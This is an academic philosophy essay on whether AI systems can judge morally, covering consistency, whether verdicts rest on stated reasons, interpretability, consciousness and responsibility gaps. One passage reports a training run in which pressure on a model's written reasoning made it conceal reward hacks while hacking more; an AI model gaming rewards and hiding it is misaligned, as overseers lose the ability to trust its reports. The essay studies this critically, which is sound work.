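People are often inconsistent as well. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72 percent of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble on saving them all. When another group was told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent chose it. That swing is bigger than most of the models' swings. The people in the study by Cheung and colleagues did better than the models, but this does not show that people are consistent in general.

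Some supposed examples of human inconsistency are less convincing. People are less willing to push someone in front of a trolley than to sacrifice one person in the impersonal version of the dilemma, and *A moral Turing test* calls this a framing effect. But pushing someone is a different act from diverting a trolley, and many philosophers think the difference matters.

Comparisons between people and models are also uneven. Each person in Sauter and Schirmer's survey saw only one version of a dilemma, so the human figures describe groups rather than individuals. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering its earlier answers, but a person who answered both versions in one sitting would notice the similarity and try to be consistent.

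Suppose a magistrate is stricter on Mondays. Her sentences are unfair, and a defendant has good grounds for complaint, but she is still judging, because on any day she gives a burglar a longer sentence than a shoplifter, and gives either of them a shorter one if he has returned the goods. Someone who set sentences by rolling dice would not be judging, even if the dice were unbiased. The difference is whether considerations such as the seriousness of the crime have enough influence on the sentence, which is a matter of degree.

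By this standard, the models look more like the magistrate than the dice. Their verdicts survive small edits and are most stable when the other party is plainly in the wrong, and their ratings of the options hold up under rewording. Format matters most in close cases, where a small change can tip the verdict. A model that says no to both questions has not judged on that occasion, but neither has a ward sister who favours discharge because she wants her lunch. Unstable weighing therefore supports the claim that models are worse judges than we would like, but it supports premise 3 less than its defenders might hope.

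A defender could also require a judge to treat her own inconsistency as a problem. When a colleague shows the magistrate her Monday sentences, she ought to be embarrassed, and to be more careful the following week. A model that sees its two answers side by side will probably withdraw one, but unless it has a memory across conversations, it may make the same mistake in the next one. This is a real weakness in how the model learns from error, but it can still weigh the considerations in front of it.

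The hospital can also use the inconsistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that if a model's verdicts on a story varied when the same question was repeated, rewording the question was also more likely to change the verdict. So the hospital could run each patient's file ten times, in several wordings, and pass every file with a split verdict to the ward sister.

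## Whether the output must rest on the right reasons

Suppose the hospital's system writes the advice labelled Cited, word for word, giving the husband's repeated question as its reason for opposing discharge. Suppose also that the network would have opposed discharge for any patient over 80 on a Friday. It then produced the most convincing explanation the file allowed, because its training rewarded explanations that doctors found convincing. The registrar reads sound advice and a sound reason for it, but that reason did not influence the advice.

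Most people would say that the system had not judged this woman's case, even though they could find no fault in what it wrote. They seem to assume that an output is a judgment only if the considerations that justify it also produced it. Philosophers call the relation between a view and the reasons for which someone holds it "basing", so we can call this assumption the *basing requirement*. It connects the conditions in premise 1. Noticing and weighing the husband's confusion makes no difference if something else produces the verdict, and a person who answers for a decision with reasons that played no part in it misleads whoever asked.

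The requirement is too strict as it stands. Suppose a registrar thinks the nurse's line is about another patient's husband, and so sends the woman home. Her verdict is mistaken and nothing justifies it, so it cannot rest on what justifies it, but she has still made a judgment. It is better to say that a judgment must rest on considerations the judge takes to bear on the question, and that a good judgment rests on considerations that do bear on it. A critic of machine judgment can then object either that the system's verdicts rest on the wrong considerations or that the system does not take anything as a reason at all. Experiments can test the first objection, but the second depends on what it is to take something as a reason.

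### The racist soldier and the sociopath

Besides their argument from uncodifiability, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that an autonomous weapon could not act for the right reasons, because it could not act for reasons at all. On one common account, someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it lead her to act. On another, she must treat some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and his colleagues think a machine cannot act for a reason on either account. In their view, even a weapon that hit only legitimate targets would not do so for the right reasons, and they use two imagined soldiers to show why this matters.

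The first soldier hates everyone of a certain ethnicity and would like to kill them. When a neighbouring state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, he enlists. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys the laws of war throughout, but he kills each of them out of hatred. The second soldier is a sociopath. He also follows the rules and takes no pleasure in harming people, but he doesn't see the harm an act would do to someone as a reason not to do it.

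Purves and his colleagues think we have a moral reason not to send either man to war, and that the same reason counts against the weapon, which resembles the sociopath. They think other considerations can outweigh this reason, for example if the weapon made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers, but that better technology would never remove it.

Both cases are disturbing, but they do not clearly show a defect in anybody's judgment. Suppose the racist aims at a man, sees him raise his hands, and lowers his rifle because the rules forbid shooting prisoners. He has applied a rule correctly to a particular case. Hatred explains why he is on the battlefield and why he enjoys it, but he decided this case by looking at the man's hands. If hatred had made him see a weapon where there was none, it would have corrupted his judgment, and he would have shot a prisoner. The example excludes this by supposing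 that he never breaks the rules, so the defect is in the man rather than in his judgment. The case of Kant's shopkeeper has the same structure, since greed makes him want fair prices but does not distort his view of what a fair price is.

The sociopath is harder to assess because the psychology is unsettled. Purves and his colleagues note that some evidence suggests psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, while other evidence suggests they recognise moral facts but are unmoved by them. They assume that their soldier cannot appreciate the reasons. If he could, he would be rather like the exhausted consultant who sees that the woman should stay in hospital and feels nothing about it. If he can't, he has only the rules to guide him, and he won't know what to do when they don't cover a situation, such as meeting an enemy soldier of about sixteen who has dropped his rifle and is crying but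 has made no sign of surrender. A soldier who cannot see why these details matter does have defective judgment, and it will show in what he does.

One could reply that people have a legitimate interest in who makes decisions about them, as well as in what is decided. A patient may reasonably refuse a doctor who despises her, even if his decisions are good. But a system with no attitudes doesn't despise anyone, so Purves and his colleagues have to say that the mere absence of reasons is objectionable. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine that could tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine escapes, because only the selective mine chooses whom to kill. They add that it would be better in other respects. Anyone who had to walk across the field would prefer the selective mine, and it is not obvious that they would be overlooking anything.

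The Friday system with a borrowed explanation is different from both soldiers, because its fault lies in what decides the case.

### Performance and competence

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, built a testing programme around this kind of fault in a *Nature* paper published in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, describes the programme, drawing on comments from one of the group, the philosopher Joshua May. The group distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs on any basis, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. He complains that researchers who credit models with moral expertise assume a capacity that nobody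 has a test for.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what a speaker knows about her language from what she does with that knowledge. A tired speaker muddles her sentences although she knows the grammar, so performance can understate competence. Haas and colleagues worry that performance can also overstate competence, which they call the *facsimile problem*.

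Later papers explain the problem differently. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) traces it to the design of language models, which does not guarantee that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning the output seems to express. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) warns that a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. A system could have either fault without the other. It might work through every case carefully but keep no commitments from one conversation to the next, or it might have firm commitments but apply them by a process unlike any human's. The basing requirement does not demand a humanlike process. A ward sister who sees at once that the woman should stay and a registrar who gets there by working through a list have reasoned differently, but both may have decided on the basis of the husband's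 confusion.

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests meant to expose imitation. Language models' training data includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so the tests need questions that aren't in that data, preferably ones where the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. According to UAB Reporter, one of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. In a similar case, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son's wife can conceive, and the son then brings up his own half-brother. Nobody in this family has committed incest, but the story shares a lot of vocabulary with stories about incest. The tests should also repeat each question in different words and formats.

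*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarial test of this sort with fables. Models had to pick a story's moral from several options, including tempting wrong ones, and the researchers then altered the material to expose shortcuts. Even the best models rejected their own earlier answers about 20 percent of the time, depending on the framing of the choice. Larger models did better, but models with extra training in reasoning did not close the gap. All of these models are now more than a year old.

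Haas and colleagues also want tests that could confirm competence, since exposing failures is not enough to establish it. In these tests, researchers add and remove relevant and irrelevant details of a case and check that the verdict depends only on the relevant ones. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

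The hospital could do this with two details, the husband's state and the day of the week. The table shows what three possible systems would advise.

| File | Decides by the husband | Decides by the day | Decides by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused husband, Friday | Keep in | Keep in | Keep in |
| Confused husband, Tuesday | Keep in | Send home | Keep in |
| Capable husband, Friday | Send home | Keep in | Keep in |
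| Capable husband, Tuesday | Send home | Send home | Send home |

On today's file, all three systems give the same verdict and could attach the same paragraph about the husband. The other rows distinguish them without anyone having to look inside the network. The third system's verdict today has a good basis and an irrelevant one, each sufficient by itself, and there may be no answer to which one it rests on. A juror is in the same position if the evidence convinces him but he also dislikes the defendant so much that he would have voted to convict anyway. We would not say that he failed to judge the evidence, but we would not want him on another jury.

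Real files contain thousands of details instead of two, so no hospital could try every combination. A system that passes might still depend on something nobody thought to vary. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their own test of whether irrelevant changes affect a model is better at detecting failure than at certifying success. We accept the same uncertainty about a new consultant, and it shrinks as she deals with more varied cases.

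In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations, of which 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether a model's verdicts actually rested on its justifications. Their searches ended in July 2025, so they missed the most recent work.

The basis for a judgment also matters outside philosophy, because a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations that whoever gives it would treat as equally binding in similar cases. If a hospital registrar says she kept a patient in because the patient's carer seemed confused, her colleagues can predict what she will do next week about a patient whose sister seems confused. They can also hold her to that reason, and tell her in advance about a carer she hasn't met. They can do none of this with an explanation made up to suit the verdict. *Anthropomorphism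 in the age of Large Language Models* lists language models' ability to argue from several incompatible moral standpoints among the obstacles to testing them. Because of this ability, a model can usually produce a respectable argument for whatever it has advised.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes using cross-examination to catch made-up explanations. Argumentation theorists have sorted everyday arguments into types, each with its own critical questions. An appeal to consequences, for example, invites questions about how likely they are and whether anything would prevent them. A made-up explanation is supposed to fail when someone challenges the particular steps of its argument, and bad ones probably will. But a good barrister can answer every question about an argument that had nothing to do with her taking the case, and a language model trained on many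 arguments may be able to do the same. Cross-examination tests whether a reason is good and whether the system can defend it, but it doesn't show that the reason produced the verdict unless the system also changes the verdict when the defence fails.

### Whether the stated reasons did the work

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they reached the verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, classified the reasoning that models gave on more than 600 trolley problems, in which someone must usually choose between letting several people die and sacrificing one. Reasoning given before a verdict tended to appeal to duties, such as the duty not to kill, while explanations given afterwards appealed much more to good consequences, such as the number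 of lives saved.

The two texts cite different kinds of consideration, which suggests that at least one of them is inaccurate, but both could be accurate. Writing out reasons can change how a model decides, so a verdict given without written reasoning may have rested on consequences, as the later explanation suggests. Or both considerations may have counted, with the model listing duties while deciding and benefits when explaining the verdict. Similarly, a politician who hesitates over breaking a promise and then tells the press how many jobs it will save has not necessarily lied. The result does show that a reader who asks a model why it reached its verdict can get different answers depending on when she asks.

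People can't reliably report their own reasons either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and were much more likely to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. If a judgment required an accurate account of its basis, much human judgment would not qualify. The basing requirement is about what the verdict rests on, so a system or a person can meet it and still describe that basis badly.

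However, developers can make a model's account less accurate by training on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions.

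If those signs are a fair measure of the hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's conduct was improving.

Advice about discharge is very different from shortcuts in training, but a hospital could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it trained its system on doctors' ratings of the written reasons, and the doctors marked down any mention of bed shortages. The system might learn to give bed shortages no weight, as the doctors presumably wanted, or it might learn to stop mentioning them while still being influenced by them. The ratings would rise in both cases. A hospital that wants to know what influences its system's advice should therefore leave the written reasons out of the training score, and compare them with how the advice changes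 when someone alters the patient's file.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, made a comparison of this kind for fairness. They kept a moral dilemma and a person's demographic identity the same, and varied only whether the text stated the identity as a label or left the model to infer it, as a reader might from a name. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common without the label. The difference remained when the models inferred the identity correctly, so failure to infer it does not explain the difference. Some of the models' fairness apparently depended on the label and not on the reasons for treating people fairly. The effect is fairly small, which suggests that most of the models' decisions did not depend on the label, but tests that always included the label would have missed it.

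### Looking inside the network

One way to find out what a verdict rests on is to examine the computation behind it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

At each layer of a network, the computation produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers fed a model short scenarios about care, recorded the activations at the last token, and averaged them. They did the same for contrasting scenarios and subtracted:

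v = (average for care scenarios) − (average for the contrasting scenarios).

The result is a direction in the space, which the researchers scaled to length 1. The further a new text's activations lie along it, the more the network's state resembles the one that scenarios about care produce. To test whether the directions worked outside the scenarios, the researchers measured the models' activations on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation, without showing the models the labels. The models separated the foundations in a way that matched the human labels. They already did so after the initial training on text alone, and later training changed the arrangement only selectively, so ratings from people did not create it.

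These results are only correlational. The network's state varies with the moral content of the text, but nothing so far shows that the network uses this information when it answers. The vector might also reflect vocabulary, since stories about care contain words such as "hurt" and "crying" more often than stories about loyalty do.

Yu and colleagues therefore intervened. While a model was running, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations,

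h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original state and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The models' moral answers shifted in predictable ways. They got similar shifts from narrower features, which they had extracted with a second network trained to break activations down into more interpretable parts. This is evidence of cause, because the researchers changed only the internal state and the output changed with it.

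Changing a network's answers by pushing it along the care direction still doesn't satisfy the basing requirement. It shows that the direction *can* affect the answers, but not that it produced a particular one. Similarly, if a surgeon could make a registrar more cautious by stimulating part of her brain, we would know that the region can affect her decisions, but not that it produced her decision in this morning's case. "Care" is also a very broad category. The reason in Cited is that this man is in charge of these tablets and may not know what day it is, and a model could be in a strongly caring state without having connected those two facts.

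A more direct experiment would run the system twice, once with the nurse's line in the file and once without it. The researchers would find the activations that represent the husband's confusion, copy only those from one run into the other, and see whether the advice changed. If it did, and if copying the activations for the day of the week made no difference, that would be good evidence that the advice rested on his confusion. Researchers already do such swaps for simpler questions. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, interpretability methods can trace causal links between representations in smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on the morally salient considerations. This limit on the methods is no reason to think that the verdicts rest on something else.

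### Moral zombies

A critic may accept that the husband's confusion caused the system's advice but deny that it was the system's *reason* for giving it. A falling barometer can cause an alarm to sound without the alarm having a reason. The critic might say that a fact becomes someone's reason only when it matters to them, and that nothing matters to a being without experience.

In 2021, the philosopher Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences, so it pulls its hand from a hot stove and feels nothing. According to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Véliz argues that algorithms can neither respond to moral reasons nor govern themselves because they are not sentient. On this account, an agent has to "feel the pull" of a reason. Véliz thinks we need some sense of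 what pleasure and pain are, though we can sympathise with kinds of pain we have not felt.

Semler replies that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. She agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information is available for memory, reasoning and so on. She imagines engineers who can give a robot any capacity except feeling, and asks whether the robot could have the four capacities that a moral agent needs.

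On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler points out that people often have these states without feeling them. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she packs her passport for Zurich without experiencing the belief. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and she may not experience the desire. These examples show that a conscious person can have unfelt beliefs and desires. Some philosophers would answer that Kaitlyn's belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind, which a robot with no conscious mind could never do. But the leading theories define belief by representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to feeling, so these critics need to defend a rival theory.

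Semler argues that a moral agent needs the concepts of wrongness, equality and pain. Pain is the hardest of these for her account because part of our concept of it comes from having felt it. She argues that a being without feeling could still have the rest of the concept. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, and this would be enough for it to work out what it ought to do. Besides using words correctly, an agent should be able to recombine its concepts, so that if it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. It must also be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention.

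Semler divides responsiveness to reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks could take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. He has to identify the injury as morally relevant, recognise that it counts against the short route, and be able to change his route because of it. If the facts had been different, he would have chosen differently. None of this seems to require feeling. Semler answers Véliz by observing that people sometimes make the right decision when they feel nothing, or when their feelings favour the wrong choice. If we learned that someone had made many sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

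This is Semler's most convincing step and the closest to the basing requirement. It also distinguishes Aleks from the barometer alarm. The alarm responds to one fact in the same way whatever else is true, while Aleks would take the short route if he were carrying a bleeding child or if the bystander moved. A fact works as a reason for him because its effect on what he does depends on how it bears on everything else he has to consider. If the hospital's system passes the test with the daughter who handles the medicines, the husband's confusion works in the system much as a reason works in a person.

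*Moral understanding.* Someone could respond to reasons by following a rulebook without understanding why it contains those rules. Semler relies on Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands a verdict can explain it in her own words, follow someone else's explanation, infer the verdict from the reason, infer the reason from the verdict, and make both inferences in similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. However, the list describes what someone can do, not what she did on a particular occasion. The Friday system with the borrowed explanation might have every ability on the list, because it could explain why a confused carer matters even though it had ignored him in reaching its verdict. So understanding in this sense is not enough to satisfy the basing requirement.

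Véliz's strongest claim is that understanding morality requires some experience of pleasure and pain to start with. Semler argues that our own experience helps us less than we suppose. In one of her examples, Mel has been sad, but this does not let her understand somebody's depression. In another, we know that it would be wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine how being hurt feels to it. These examples do not quite refute Véliz's claim, because anyone who has been hurt knows that pain is bad for whoever has it, and may be extending that knowledge to the octopus. Semler acknowledges that everyone in her examples is conscious and that no known being understands morality without consciousness, which makes her conclusion partly speculative. She thinks she has at least shifted the burden to Véliz, who would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough unless one has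 felt it, and how having felt some pain would help with questions about broken promises, for example.

Semler then considers the objection that such a robot would have no motivation to act morally. Véliz writes that when we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us. Semler answers that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. Some people help others because it is right, or for the other person's sake. Her robot could want others to be well off, and might have fewer selfish wants than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

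Rejecting egoism does not prove as much as Semler needs. A mother who gets up at night for a sick child is not after her own pleasure, but she may still be acting from a felt concern, and might not get up without it. Semler's case depends on the separate claim that a desire is whatever joins with beliefs to produce action. If that is right, some states of a trained network might count as desires. But if a desire has to be felt, none of them do unless the network is conscious. Semler grants that something would have to do what feelings do in people, and that building it would be difficult.

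The last objection she considers is that she has described a weaker kind of agent and kept the old name for it. She answers by asking which capacity is missing and why it requires consciousness. Some critics have an answer, because on their theories, being responsible consists partly in having emotions, and she accepts that her argument will not persuade them. She thinks that simple chatbots are not moral agents and that there is a long way to go before any machine is one.

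Feeling the pull of a reason does not guarantee acting on it, either. Suppose a registrar once sent an elderly man home on a Friday and he died over the weekend. Since then, she has found grounds for keeping in every patient over 80 who is due to leave on a Friday, without noticing the pattern. Today she reads the nurse's line, feels a pang for the old couple, and keeps the woman in. She sincerely believes she did it because of the husband. Her colleagues could check this by looking at how she handles similar couples when the discharge is due on a Tuesday, and the hospital would have to check its system the same way.

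## Accepting responsibility for a judgment

Suppose the registrar follows the advice labelled Missed and sends the woman home. Two days later an ambulance brings her back, because her husband gave her one morning's blood pressure tablets three times. Her daughter asks who decided that this was safe. Someone types the question into the hospital's system, which replies, "I take full responsibility for this mistake."

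Few daughters would be satisfied with that. According to premise 4, the system has not accepted responsibility for anything, whatever it prints. But the premise doesn't explain what accepting responsibility involves, or why a judgment needs it. If the system cannot accept responsibility, it may not have judged at all, or it may have judged but have no right to decide for other people.

### Three senses of responsibility

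In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses what she values. She is *accountable* for it if other people can fairly demand that she act differently, and blame or sanction her if she doesn't. If a young architect gives up work she believes in for a dull, secure job, the choice is attributable to her and we may think it timid, but she isn't accountable to us for it because she has wronged nobody. In 2011 David Shoemaker argued for a third sense, in which someone is *answerable* for an act if we can ask her for her reasons. A mother may have no reasons to give for still loving a son who has done something terrible, even though her love tells us a great deal about her.

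The registrar may be responsible for the discharge in all these senses, but each requires something different of her. For the discharge to be attributable to her, she needs values that last longer than one decision. If she habitually plays down what relatives notice, the discharge was typical of her, but if a colleague had slipped a sedative into her coffee, we would learn very little about her from it. To be answerable, she must be able to give her reasons and revise them. She might say that she relied on the ticked box, and the daughter might reply that her father hasn't managed his own tablets since the spring. The registrar then has to recognise that the box was a poor reason. To be accountable, she must have been able to do better and must have something to lose, such as her job, her good name or her peace of mind. The daughter will also want her to be able to make amends by apologising,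 correcting the record and changing how the ward checks on carers.

People who write about responsible machines often use "responsible" in different senses. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that some ask whether an AI system can deserve punishment, while others are concerned with the obligation to explain and justify conduct. A system could explain its conduct well even if punishing it would be absurd.

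### Being responsible and taking responsibility

People can be responsible in every one of these senses and refuse to admit it, so accepting responsibility takes more than being responsible. Susan Wolf discusses it in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001). She compares two equally careless lorry drivers, one of whom kills a child while the other happens to meet nobody. Wolf thinks they are equally to blame. But if the first driver pointed this out and felt no worse than the second, we would think there was something wrong with him. She describes an unnamed virtue that involves treating the effects of what we do as our own, including some that were bad luck.

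In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, David Enoch (2012) compares taking responsibility to making a promise. When I promise you something, I take on an obligation I did not have before. I can also make myself responsible for something by taking responsibility for it, and sometimes I ought to. A father whose small son breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but he should still apologise and offer to pay.

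Premise 1 requires a judge to accept responsibility, as Wolf and Enoch describe. Aristotle's account of voluntary action and Kant's account of imputation require only that a judge *be* responsible. A defender who also wants to require acceptance needs another argument for it.

### An immune judge, a dying adviser and an evasive consultant

One way to look for such an argument is to take people who clearly judge, remove some part of their responsibility, and see whether they stop judging.

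In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed no one to represent the girl, who believed the surgeons were removing her appendix. After she married, she learned the truth and sued. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue the judge, because judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts.

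Stump's decision was appalling, and he made so little effort to find out about the girl's case that one might say he never really judged it. But his immunity can't be the reason, because every careful judge in Indiana had it too. Immunity from damages also removes only part of a judge's accountability. Judges usually have to give reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and they can lose their posts. If a country abolished all of this, a conscientious judge there would still listen to both sides and worry about what sentence to give.

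American courts have defended judicial immunity by arguing that judges would decide worse if they feared a lawsuit from whoever lost. If so, having something to lose can distort a judgment as well as improve it. A doctor terrified of complaints may keep every elderly patient in hospital, including those who would be safer at home.

The dying adviser is a retired ward sister with a day or two to live. Her niece, a registrar, describes the husband who keeps asking what day it is, and the aunt tells her to keep his wife in hospital and get someone to talk to him. The aunt will die before anyone knows whether this was right, so nobody will question her about it and she won't be able to make amends. Her advice is still a judgment, and quite possibly the best one anybody makes about this patient.

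The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a similar example from the philosopher Stephen Kershnar. Someone who is about to die of natural causes may use force to defend others from an attack, even though nobody will be able to hold her to account for her mistakes. The article objects that what matters is whether she would *deserve* blame, not whether she will be there to receive it. Likewise, if the aunt hadn't bothered to listen to her niece, she would have deserved blame even on her last day. Her case therefore shows that a judge doesn't need a future in which others can hold her to account, but not that something that could never deserve blame can judge.

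Suppose a consultant correctly decides on Thursday to keep a patient in, then on Monday tells the angry family that it was the registrar's idea. If accepting responsibility were part of judging, her lie on Monday would mean that she had not judged on Thursday. A defender might answer that only her attitude on Thursday counts. But suppose she had already planned to blame the registrar if anyone complained. She still read the notes, saw the danger and decided what to do. Her plan was to avoid responsibility for that judgment, so she must have made one.

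These cases suggest that people can judge without accepting blame. It is harder to give up a weaker requirement, that someone who judges must hold to a view until they get a reason to change it. Suppose the daughter asks a family friend whether her mother should come home. He says no. Her father says he would like his wife back, so the friend says yes, and when the daughter frowns he says no again. Nobody has told him anything new. Most of us would say that he has no judgment on the matter, only a wish to please whoever spoke last. The evasive consultant does have a judgment, because she meets the weaker requirement even though she will not admit in public that the view is hers.

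So judging plausibly requires some commitment to a verdict and a readiness to revise it in response to reasons. This is close to answerability, and much less than premise 1 requires. Facing consequences for mistakes, apologising and making amends seem to belong to the separate question of who should have the power to decide for others.

### Who may decide for others

If the consultant's colleagues find out what she did, they may well stop letting her run the ward, even though they would have no complaint about her medical judgment. They would object that she leaves other people to bear the consequences of her decisions, and that the next family she talks to won't be able to rely on what she tells them.

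Some legal writers make the same distinction about machines. *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility* reluctantly accepts that there could be robot judges but strictly denies that we ought to allow them. A defender of premise 1 could not hold both views so easily, because if accepting responsibility were part of judging, a robot that could not accept it would not be a judge at all. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) includes moral discretion and political accountability among the criteria for a good judge. It argues that a machine judge would need moral and social intuition, a sophisticated ability to explain itself, and the ability to receive feedback from the public, all far beyond what was available at the time. Models have since become much better at giving explanations, but receiving feedback from the public depends on whether citizens have any way to make the court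 listen.

The problem affects lawyers as well as judges. In *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, Swisher points out that the profession's ethical rules assume that people practise law, though he expects machines to do most legal work in future. Rules about loyalty or competence work partly because a lawyer who breaks them can lose her licence. A machine has no career to protect, so a regulator would have to direct the threat at whoever sells or operates it.

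Someone accused of a crime may still prefer an accurate machine to a responsible but mediocre judge. Cox (2026) considers the idea of a right to a better decision and asks what "better" means. This is easy to say when the question is whether a signature is genuine, but much harder when choosing between two sentences for burglary, where a defendant may also want someone with authority to hear him out and defend the sentence to his face. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, raises the longer-term concern that AI adjudication disrupts courts' ability to help a society see what it has overlooked. For example, courts took a long time to see that a woman who went back to a violent husband might have had nowhere else to go, and a system trained on the earlier rulings might have repeated them for even longer.

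### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument about machines and responsibility in 2004. It starts from the idea that we should not blame people for what they could not control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates this with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage. Matthias argued that machines that learn put their makers and users in a similar position:

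1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen or prevented it.
2. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have foreseen, even when it works as they intended.
3. The machine itself is not a fit subject for blame.
4. So some harms will have nobody who can fairly answer for them.

Matthias argues that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take on the responsibility (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025).

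Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. But the programmers gave fair warning that the machine might choose the wrong targets, and the officer who launched it did not decide whom it would attack. Sparrow thinks we cannot punish the machine either, because it cannot suffer in the right way. He concludes that using such weapons is unjust, since the least we owe our enemies is that somebody accept responsibility for their deaths. His argument supports making acceptance of responsibility a condition on who may decide to kill. It doesn't require him to deny that the aircraft judged, and he supposes that it had reasons for what it did.

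The most obvious reply is that people knew the machine was unpredictable and used it anyway, so they are responsible for what it does. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, report the usual answer: if such machines are safer overall, refusing to use them would throw away their benefits. I think this answer misses the point of the reply. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 2 percent risk of paralysis may be right to recommend it, but she still has to face the patient if it goes wrong. Similarly, people can be justified in choosing to use the system and still have something to answer for.

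Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggest treating the machines as we treat bridges. If engineers properly design a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000, nobody is to blame. The Gradient objects that we could then treat well-trained soldiers the same way and stop asking whether a soldier who commits a war crime deserves punishment. But it accepts the comparison for weapons that armies have now or will have soon, since these do not make moral choices. A defender who thinks the hospital's system is only a tool should probably accept it too. For her, the overdose is like a rare side effect of a drug, and the hospital needs to ask whether it chose, tested and used the product with reasonable care. The gap is most troubling for people who think the machine really decides.

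### Control without moral perception

In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) examines the step in Matthias's argument that rules out holding the machine itself responsible. He takes two conditions for responsibility from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The agent must control the action and know what he is doing. Yang thinks an advanced machine could meet the first condition but not the second.

Yang's example is a system that coordinates the response to an environmental crisis. It weighs fairness to future generations against the needs of people alive today, and revises its priorities when it receives new information. If officials tell it to cut emissions, it may propose funding clean-energy research instead. A critic will say that the system isn't really in control because designers gave it its ultimate goal. Yang answers that people don't choose their ultimate goal either, and one can answer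 Gounaris and colleagues in much the same way. If the officials overrule the system and make it carry out a plan it argued against, Yang would excuse it, as we excuse people who act under coercion.

Yang's treatment of control is sensible, although his conclusion follows partly from the definition. He is writing about systems that can choose their own ethical standards and act on their own judgment in new situations, and any such system would obviously have a good deal of control. He does not claim that present systems can do this.

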